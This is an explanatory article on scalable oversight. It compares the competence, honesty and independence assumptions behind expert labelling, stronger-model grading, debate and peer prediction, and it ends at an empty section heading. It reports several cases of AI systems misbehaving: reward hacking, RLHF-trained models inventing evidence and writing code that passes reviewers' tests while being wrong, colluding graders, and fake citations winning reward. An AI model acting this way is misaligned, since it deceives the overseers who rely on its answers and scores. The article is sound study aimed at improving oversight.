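# What peer prediction, expert-labelled feedback, stronger-model grading and debate must each trust

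## Evaluating a model when its answers are hard to check

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by comparing its answers with a key of correct answers, called the ground truth, that someone established independently of the evaluation. Many of the tasks that people now give to models have no key. Nobody knows in advance, for example, whether a new proof holds or whether a change to a large program will misbehave next month. A person or another model then has to judge the answer without a key. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people, or systems they trust, can supervise models more capable than the supervisor. Developers use the resulting scores both to compare models and to train them, so scoring errors can distort the comparisons and affect the next model.

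A proof in mathematical physics shows how hard a model's answer can be to check. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory "exists", meaning that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a firm mathematical footing. Nobody had proved this before, though Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes a larger effort could have done so by the 1990s. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the proof ran to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI kept it private while a committee of five physicists checked it. The committee declared itself satisfied on November 10, but its members still said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics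 is trustworthy*.

The physicists had a second version of the proof, which most overseers would lack, supplied by OpenAI in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. People still had to find out whether the theorem proved was the theorem announced, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee's own account, that this was the hard part. The formal statement that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University raises an objection that no proof checker can settle. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the result is a weak form of existence, which the official prize rules exclude unless the solver also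 establishes further properties of the theory.

Most hard answers come with less support than this one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts earlier in October, with Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results. Code patches can also be hard to check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked models to hide a flaw in a short program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on one input the model had picked. A reviewer who only reruns the tests would miss such a flaw.

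### Four ways to get a score

In expert-labelled feedback, a human expert reads the question and the model's answer, then marks the answer right or wrong. Sometimes the expert instead compares two answers and says which is better. The score is the share of answers marked right, or a rating computed from many comparisons. The Yang–Mills committee was doing a version of this, with one very long answer to label.

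In stronger-model grading, a model replaces the expert as the grader. It sees the question and the answer and returns a mark or a preference, which becomes the score directly. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The method is attractive because a grader can mark tens of thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. The usual argument for trusting the marks is that the grader is more capable than the model it grades.

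In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a model. Each debater can see and attack the other's arguments. The judge reads the transcript and picks the side that seems correct, and that debater wins while the other loses. According to Engels and colleagues, a weak judge may be unable to verify a persuasive claim alone, but an opponent has a reason to expose its inconsistency.

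Peer prediction scores answers without anyone marking them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the predictor, states how probable one participant's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's. The second participant scores well if its answer raises that probability, averaged over all pairings. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which applies the method to language models, gives the intuition that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, whereas someone who gets it wrong cannot help anyone predict the better answer. The paper calls the predictor an "expert", although it may be a tiny model that knows very little. The scores can rank participants, but they do not give the share of questions each got right.

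### What each scheme has to trust

A trust assumption is a condition on a person or model in an evaluation scheme that must hold for the scores to track the truth, but that the scheme itself does not check. For example, a reader of a Lean proof need not trust its author to have avoided logical gaps, because the proof checker checks for them. But until someone examines the formal statement, the reader must trust that it means what the announcement claims. Trust assumptions can concern any person or model in the scheme, but most concern the overseer, which is the expert, grader, judge or predictor that supplies the evaluating judgement.

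Competence is the assumption that the overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires less skill than producing the answer, since people can often check work they could not have done. But competence is easy to overestimate, because readers rely on cues that models can reproduce. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, UCLA mathematician Terence Tao says that poor mathematicians used to reveal themselves by writing badly and stressing the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". An expert who judges human proofs well may therefore do worse on a model's proofs, and nobody could tell this from the expert's record on human proofs. For a predictor, competence means only the ability to estimate how one answer affects the likelihood of another.

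Honesty is the assumption that the overseer reports what it sees. An expert who finds a flaw may still pass the answer to please a client or finish the work faster. A model used as a grader may recognise an error and give a high mark anyway, if its training has taught it to. A dishonest label looks the same as an incompetent one, but more expertise doesn't help when the overseer already knows the answer is wrong. Peer prediction aims to produce honesty through its payoffs. Its designers want the scheme to be incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each party's best strategy when the others are honest. This still depends on the others being honest, and it works only on a model that responds to the payoffs.

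Independence is the assumption that the parties' errors or reports are not coordinated. It can fail without any intent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on October 7 because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. Anyone who had treated the three papers as separate evidence for the construction would have counted one mistake three times. Researchers call it shared error when two models make the same mistake more often than chance would produce. In collusion, models deliberately coordinate on reports that raise their scores without being more truthful. Engels and colleagues state that their form of debate assumes debaters who really oppose each other, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion among participants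 as an open problem.

None of the four schemes provides independence automatically, but engineers can sometimes build it into a system. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel, the small core of Lean's checker, in several programming languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

| Scheme | Competence | Honesty | Independence |
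|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Expert can spot the flaw | Expert labels as they believe | Experts do not all err alike |
| Stronger-model grading | Grader can spot the flaw | Grader marks as it judges | Grader and model do not share errors |
| Debate | Debaters find flaws; judge can follow | Judge rules as the arguments warrant | Debaters really oppose each other |
| Peer prediction | Predictor's probabilities are informative | Predictor and other participants report honestly | Participants do not collude or share errors |

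### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A scheme can tolerate a good deal of overseer error if the error is random. We can write an overseer's score for an answer as q + b + e, where q is the answer's real quality, b is a bias that recurs whenever overseers of this kind score answers of this kind, and e is random error. Averaging the scores of n overseers who judge the answer independently shrinks the typical size of the random error in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged.

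Suppose eleven experts each have a 70% chance of labelling an answer correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the experts always err together, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single expert. Now suppose the answer contains a flaw that most readers miss, so that each expert, again judging independently, has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 25% of the time, less often than a single expert.

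Partly correlated errors also limit how much averaging helps. If each overseer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n overseers' errors has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρσ², however large n becomes. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand overseers is no more precise than the average of five independent ones.

A grader's bias can distort a ranking of models when it favours some models over others. For example, a grader that overrates confident prose may rank a model too high if that model writes more confidently than the rest. Bias that adds ten points to every answer leaves the order unchanged.

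### Ranking models once, and training them on the score

Using a score as a training reward exposes its weaknesses more than using it once to rank finished models, because training searches for answers that score well, including those that exploit the score's flaws. In their training experiments, Qiu and colleagues had several models answer each question, used the scheme to rank the answers, and trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. This also trains the model to prefer whatever the scheme wrongly rewards.

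Selecting the top-scoring answer causes part of the problem, even before any model has learned anything. Suppose the quality of a hundred answers and the scorer's errors follow independent bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the mean will come from real quality and half from the scorer's error. Overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel in an average over all hundred answers, but picking the highest score favours overestimates.

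Training then repeats the selection many thousands of times. A model can learn to raise its score by exploiting an error that recurs, such as a grader's bias towards long answers, but not one that is random each time. Researchers call this reward hacking. A bias too small to change the ranking of existing models may therefore still do harm when the scores are used as a reward, because training moves the model towards the answers whose scores the bias inflates most.

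A score may influence a model's answers even when it is used only for evaluation. A model that reasons before it answers may work out what the scorer rewards and adjust its answers. Qiu and colleagues say that the incentives of peer prediction could act on a model either through training on the scores or through such reasoning. If a model does neither, the theory gives no guarantee, and experiments are needed to show whether the score still ranks it correctly.

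### The capability gap

All of these conditions are harder to meet when the model is much more capable than its overseer. Researchers measure this difference, called the capability gap, in ways that do not always give the same result.

The simplest measure is model size, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model. Qiu and colleagues define the gap as the participant's size divided by the predictor's. In their tests of resistance to deception, participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters and predictors had 0.135 to 7 billion, so the largest ratio was 200 to 1. Size is easy to find when a model's developer publishes it. It is a fair guide to ability within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, but a poor one across families or years, since a newer small model may well beat an older large one. It also can't be used to compare a model with a human expert.

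Benchmark scores compare the model and the overseer on questions with known answers. If one gets 90% right and the other 60%, the gap is 30 points. This is closer to what people mean by ability, and people can take the same test. But the scores are less informative near the top of the scale, where two very different models may both get 98%. They may also be weak evidence of performance on questions without known answers.

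Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a scale. Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer with rating E_G and a model that tries to defeat it with rating E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. These ratings measure skill at the oversight game. For general ability the paper uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and it acknowledges that these may partly reflect what people like rather than what models can do. A gap in general ability need not produce an equal gap in game skill. Below some level of general ability a player cannot play the game at all, and above another level more ability brings no more wins. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses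 always draw. If an overseer is 400 points behind in general ability but only 200 behind in a particular game, it wins about 24% of the time instead of 9%. The gap in general ability alone therefore does not determine how hard a given answer will be to oversee.

In stronger-model grading, the most capable model in existence has, by definition, no stronger grader. Its developer can instead use people, a weaker model, or a copy of the model, which is likely to share its errors. Outsiders may reach this limit sooner, because the best model is sometimes unreleased. A model that leads overall may still be weaker than another in some narrow field. A stronger grader is then available for that field, provided that someone can establish which model is stronger without already knowing the answers.

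## What expert-labelled feedback asks of its experts

When no stronger grader exists, developers can still use human experts. They train models on the experts' labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an expert's mistake passes through several more steps before it affects the model.

### From an expert's choice to a reward

A developer samples two answers to the same question from the model, and an expert picks the better one. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer so that its scores predict the experts' choices. The first model then writes new answers, most of which no expert sees. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

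The procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Most of the tasks needed at most five hours of a person's time. The method was meant for behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, which is far easier to judge than a long proof.

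To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores one point higher, the expert is predicted to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. This is the Elo formula on a different scale. The developer fits the reward model by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the comparisons, which makes the experts' choices as probable as possible under the model.

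The formula allows for experts sometimes picking the worse answer, most often when two answers are close, but it has no term for a mistake that most experts make. If they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to the correct one 70% of the time, the best fit scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and further comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random, but this correction can't reverse a preference that most raters share. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the same formula and warns that leaving a systematic bias out of the model can lead to poor estimates of what people prefer.

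The reward model adds errors even when the experts are right. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising after a separate measure of quality had begun to fall. Developers usually watch the reward and the distance the model has moved from its starting point, but neither showed the decline. Fresh labels can help. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But this works only if the experts judge the new answers correctly.

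### Being right where the model is wrong

An expert can be accurate overall and still give labels that are of little use. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. An expert who approves every answer is then right 90% of the time but never catches an error. Expert-labelled feedback requires experts who are right more often than not on the answers the model gets wrong.

As with the eleven experts earlier, adding raters helps only when they meet this condition. If five raters judge an answer independently, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

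10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

When five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. That falls to 16.3% on an answer misleading enough that each rater is right only 30% of the time.

Misleading answers may be rare at first, but training on the labels makes them a larger share of the errors. For example, suppose that 10% of a model's wrong answers are misleading and that raters spot the rest with their usual 70% accuracy. Suppose also that after each round of training the model makes each kind of error in proportion to how often raters approved it in the previous round. Real training is less regular, but it has the same tendency.

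| Rounds of training | Misleading share of errors, one rater | Errors approved, one rater | Misleading share of errors, five raters | Errors approved, five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% | 36% | 41% |
| 2 | 38% | 45% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 59% | 53% | 94% | 79% |

The panel of five at first approves a smaller share of the errors than the single rater does, but after one round it approves a larger share, because it rejects ordinary errors so reliably that most of the remaining errors are misleading. If the developer accepts only answers that all five raters approve, very few errors get through at first, but misleading ones make up even more of them, because a misleading error gets through 69 times as often as an ordinary one.

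The model may still be improving overall, since correct answers earn approval too. If each rater is also right 70% of the time about correct answers, a majority of five approves them 83.7% of the time, as often as it approves misleading errors, so the reward favours neither. The model may well learn to answer correctly the questions it is able to answer, but on the rest, only a misleading answer will reliably win approval.

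### Raters against a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading real raters. They chose tasks with known answers, hid the answers from the raters, and compared the raters' verdicts on the work of a model before and after it was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The raters were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs.

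For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, their reviewers had relied on about that many simple tests.

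| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. On the story questions, the raters also ended up recognising fewer than half of the wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the share they recognised fell from 59% before training to 35% after it. If their mistakes were independent and every wrong answer were equally deceptive, a majority of five raters would have caught 67% of the errors before training, which is more than a single rater, but only 23% afterwards, which is fewer.

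The raters were still making an effort. The programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the reviewer wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained model is named MisleadLM in the study's published code.

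The study became a standard reference for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since attributed much of the effect to bugs in its training set-up. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the training code cut them off after 482. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the text the model received. The reward model received none of the story. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, and Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions it.

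They then reran one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study. They ran only small checks on programming, and found that the training code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

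After this criticism, the study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. It is still reasonable evidence about how such answers affect raters, because nobody has shown that the raters' verdicts were wrongly recorded or scored. The rerun also fits the point about questions a model can't answer. The model in the rerun could see the story and learned to answer correctly, whereas the original model was given a cut-off story and could gain approval only by sounding right. A question beyond a model's ability puts it in a similar position, even when the code works properly.

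### Experts who take longer

Specialists' errors do not disappear just because they have more time, though using real specialists and giving them time is the usual response to the difficulty of judging a stranger's answer in three minutes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 12 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

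These mathematicians made that many mistakes in work they had checked, even though nobody had trained a model to mislead them. An error in a problem need not make its official answer wrong, but wrong official answers lower strong models' scores the most. If a third of the answers in a key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 67%, while a model too weak to solve the affected problems would lose nothing, so the key would understate the gap between the two.

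OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of health conversations, tested whether experts could still improve a model's answers. Physicians wrote the best replies they could, sometimes starting from models' replies. On average they improved on replies from models of September 2024, but not on replies from models of April 2025. A model scored all the replies against criteria that physicians had written, so the result depends partly on that model's scoring. The result also doesn't show that physicians had lost the ability to judge replies, since a physician may notice a dangerous dose in one reply without being able to raise the average quality of a hundred. But physicians' corrections would have been a poor source of better training answers for the newer models.

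Experts could still reject a model's AI research in the summer of 2026. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked it for a paper worth publishing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

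The two reviewers objected to the substance as well as the prose. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. A hurried reader might well have missed that leap, because the agents had done the engineering competently and reported their negative results honestly.

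The test was easy in two ways. Kirgis and colleagues describe the papers as unambiguously poor, and nobody had trained the agents on these reviewers' verdicts, so the agents could not have learned what would get past them. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions themselves by other methods. The study shows that people who have worked on a question for months can recognise a bad answer to it, but not whether they would catch a subtle error in a good one.

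### What specialists and critics can add

The best argument for using specialists is that less specialised reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A specialist in the exact question should do better, and under the accuracy condition, raising a rater's accuracy from 40% to 60% helps more than adding any number of raters at 40%.

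But specialists of that kind are scarce. The "shadow evaluations" by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers because each required days of review. A developer who needs thousands of labels can't get them this way. Some answers also draw on several fields, so no single specialist can judge the whole. Without an answer key, the developer can't measure whether a specialist is above 50% on the model's errors. A test on older questions with known answers helps only if the model's new errors resemble the old ones.

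Critique assistance aims to make experts more accurate by having a model list possible flaws in an answer for the expert to check. Checking flaws takes less skill than finding them unaided. The FrontierMath review suggests that this can work well, because it turned up errors that the original vetting had missed. However, the expert depends on the model to list any flaws the expert would miss alone. A critique can also be persuasive when the flaw it describes isn't there.

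The agents in the NeurIPS study also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers listed the damning objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A human expert given the same list would still have to decide which flaws were fatal. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than the experts'. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had recognised poor quality or would have rejected anything.

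Misleading answers would be a harder test for a critic than ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assisted evaluation, whether by critique, generated tests or debate, had not tried their methods on such answers. A critic that catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may do much worse on the errors that remain after a model has been trained against it.

### Effort, interests and borrowed labels

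Expert-labelled feedback assumes that experts report their honest judgement and have done the work needed to form one. A rater paid per answer earns more by skipping slow checks, such as opening the citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. If raters reward citations without opening them, a model can get the same reward for fake ones.

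One remedy is to pay for accuracy, but that requires knowing which labels are accurate. Wen and colleagues paid their story raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They could do this because they knew the correct answers. When nobody knows the answer, the employer can pay for time or for agreement with other raters. Paying for agreement rewards a rater for guessing what the others will say, even when the rater has seen a flaw that they missed.

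A conflict of interest can distort labels even when the rater works hard. It arises whenever a rater stands to gain from the verdict, for example through a job, a grant or a reputation staked on an earlier claim. If the conflict is disclosed, readers can discount the verdict, though they won't know by how much. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the expert reviews so that others could check the judgement, though the logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions remained private.

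The newest threat to honest labelling is that raters can hand the task to a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that as many as 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Multiple-choice labels contain no prose to check for signs of machine writing. Checking whether workers agree can make matters worse, because two workers who copy from the same model will agree more than two who think for themselves. In one of the study's datasets, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

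Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted peer prediction to score the workers. The employer first asks a language model to label the same questions. A worker gains credit for agreeing with another worker on the same question, and loses credit for matching that worker's label on a different question that the language model labelled the same way. A worker who copies the language model should match other workers about as often in both cases, so the gains and losses cancel. Workers gain more credit than they lose when they notice something that the language model missed and another worker also noticed.

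The researchers tested this on two collections of human labels: 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 comparisons between answers from language models. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied a language model, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. They then measured the chance that a real worker would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the comparisons, when the copied labels came from GPT-4, the new method averaged 0.85 and the best of four older methods averaged 0.70. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, the new method fell to 0.77 or below and the older ones to 0.45 or below.

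These results cover only lazy cheating. The full guarantee extends to workers who form their own view and then blend it with a model's, but only if the employer's sample accounts for nearly everything the copied labels have in common. When Zhang and colleagues checked, labels from the same language model remained related after they allowed for another sample from it. They conclude that catching every kind of cheat may require checking many labels against the truth. The method did best when the employer sampled the same language model that the cheats used, but an employer may not know which model that is. Because the cheats were simulated, Zhang and colleagues had to treat all the original workers as honest, although some may not have been.

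Both collections asked for opinions, on which people are the authority. On a factual question, a worker who copies a good model's answer may submit a more accurate label than a worker who answers honestly. But the developer then mistakes a model's grade for an expert's. If that model is related to the one under evaluation, it may approve the errors that the experts were hired to catch.

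## What stronger-model grading asks of the grader

In stronger-model grading, a developer openly uses a model's verdicts, rather than getting them from workers who were paid for their own judgment. The developer can therefore choose the model, write its instructions and test it beforehand. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the grader as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), which takes an answer x and its context C, such as the question and marking instructions, and returns a verdict ŷ.

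### From a single mark to a training reward

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes two common kinds of verdict. The grader can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. Comparisons show small differences better, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring single answers takes fewer verdicts, but the scores are likely to shift more when the developer changes graders.

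A developer can narrow the grader's task by adding a reference answer or a rubric to the context. With a reference answer that someone knows to be correct, the grader only has to check whether the answer being graded matches it. With a rubric, which is a list of criteria, the grader checks whether the answer meets each one. For a medical answer, one criterion might be that it gives the maximum dose.

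A grader's verdict can also serve as a training reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models in fields where answers can't be checked exactly, notes that selecting answers by an approximate judgement raises their expected quality but does not guarantee a correct one. Developers also use graders to filter artificial training data for new models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems either treat the grader's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several wordings.

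Anthropic relied on its own model, Claude, to grade Claude's role in the company's AI research and development. In September 2026, it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including chat messages. Claude studied how the tasks were carried out, and a separate Claude grader rated them on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

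The headline figure depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3. If the grader had rated a tenth of that work AL4 instead, the headline figure would have risen by over six points. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of these reach a person, so models alone handle the rest.

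### What the marks depend on

The grader has to be more accurate than the graded model on the questions it marks. Developers usually test a grader against experts' labels, but these may be scarce. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts had scored only 15 of the 54 cases used to test graders of code quality. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

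The grader also has to report what it detects, and it must not favour answers for their style, length or similarity to its own. These biases matter most when the grader can't determine which answer is right and has little else to base its grade on.

### Marking by agreement

The simplest way to grade without an answer key is for the grader to answer each question itself and mark the model right whenever their answers match. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the grader is right 85% of the time, and a newer model is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 80.75% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.75%, so the newer model scores 81.5%. A copy of the grader scores 100%, or slightly less if its answers vary between runs, so the less accurate model ranks first.

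The grader's low accuracy alone would not cause this reversal. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) simulated a grader that gave the correct label only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked models almost perfectly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Random mistakes lower every good model's score but leave a better model ahead of a worse one.

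The models' ranking reverses when some share more of the grader's mistakes than others. Suppose each newer model correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some the grader gets wrong. Each time it corrects one of the grader's mistakes, its answer no longer matches the grader's, so it loses a mark.

| Model's true accuracy | Score if its mistakes are independent of the grader's | Score if it is right wherever the grader is |
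|---|---|---|
| 85% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% |

Real models fall between the two columns. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, grade the ten leading models of July 2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

A grader that often agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. If its marks match the truth 85% of the time for every model, its errors can raise one model's score by up to 15 points and lower another's by as much. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to be right only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by one or two.

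### How many expert labels a grader can save

A developer can correct a grader's bias by collecting true labels for a random sample of the answers. In the example with independent mistakes, the grader's marks average 81.5%. If the true score in the sample is 13.5 points higher than the grader's, the developer adds the difference and gets 95%. The sample limits how precise the correction can be, so the grader's value depends on how many fewer true labels the developer needs than if they averaged the true labels alone.

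Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader no more accurate than the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. They assume that the developer samples answers at random, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the grader's marks are right at least half the time. They also assume that the method used to correct for the grader's errors is unbiased, meaning it gives the true score on average. The limit holds however many answers the grader marks.

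The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the true scores and the grader's marks. With unlimited marks, the best correction makes each true label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better under these assumptions. The remaining step is to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half.

Their argument for graders that give probabilities makes the reason fairly easy to see. Let b be the model's true accuracy, and let r be the probability that an answer is right given the grader's mark. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If the developer uses r to predict the score, the expected squared error is

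r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r).

If the grader used r to guess at random, saying "right" with probability r, it would be mistaken with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice that squared error. The model is mistaken 1 − b of the time, so if the grader is mistaken at least as often, its average squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. A developer who ignored the grader and always predicted b would have an average squared error of b(1 − b). The grader therefore leaves at least 1/(2b) of the original uncertainty, which is at least half because b is at most 1.

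In the example, where the grader is right 85% of the time and the model 95%, ρ² is about 0.154. Each expert label is then worth about 1.18 labels used without the grader, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 still needs about 846. If the newer model is right wherever the grader is, ρ² falls to about 0.006, and the developer needs 994. Even a grader that matches the model's 95% can raise a label's worth to at most 1.9, and only if it never passes a wrong answer. Out of 100 answers, it would then reject the five wrong ones and five right ones, so half its rejections would be wrong.

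Tests on real models were consistent with the theorem. On MMLU, right-or-wrong marks doubled the value of a label only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded answers to open-ended chat questions, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but stayed below it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any grader that meets its assumptions.

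The bound applies to the number of labels needed to measure a model's accuracy, so a grader may be more useful for other purposes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied how to find the best few items in a list. A cheap grader, once corrected for bias, could find a given share of them for less money than a frontier model, though the frontier model found all of them for about 42 cents.

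### Graders on hard mathematics

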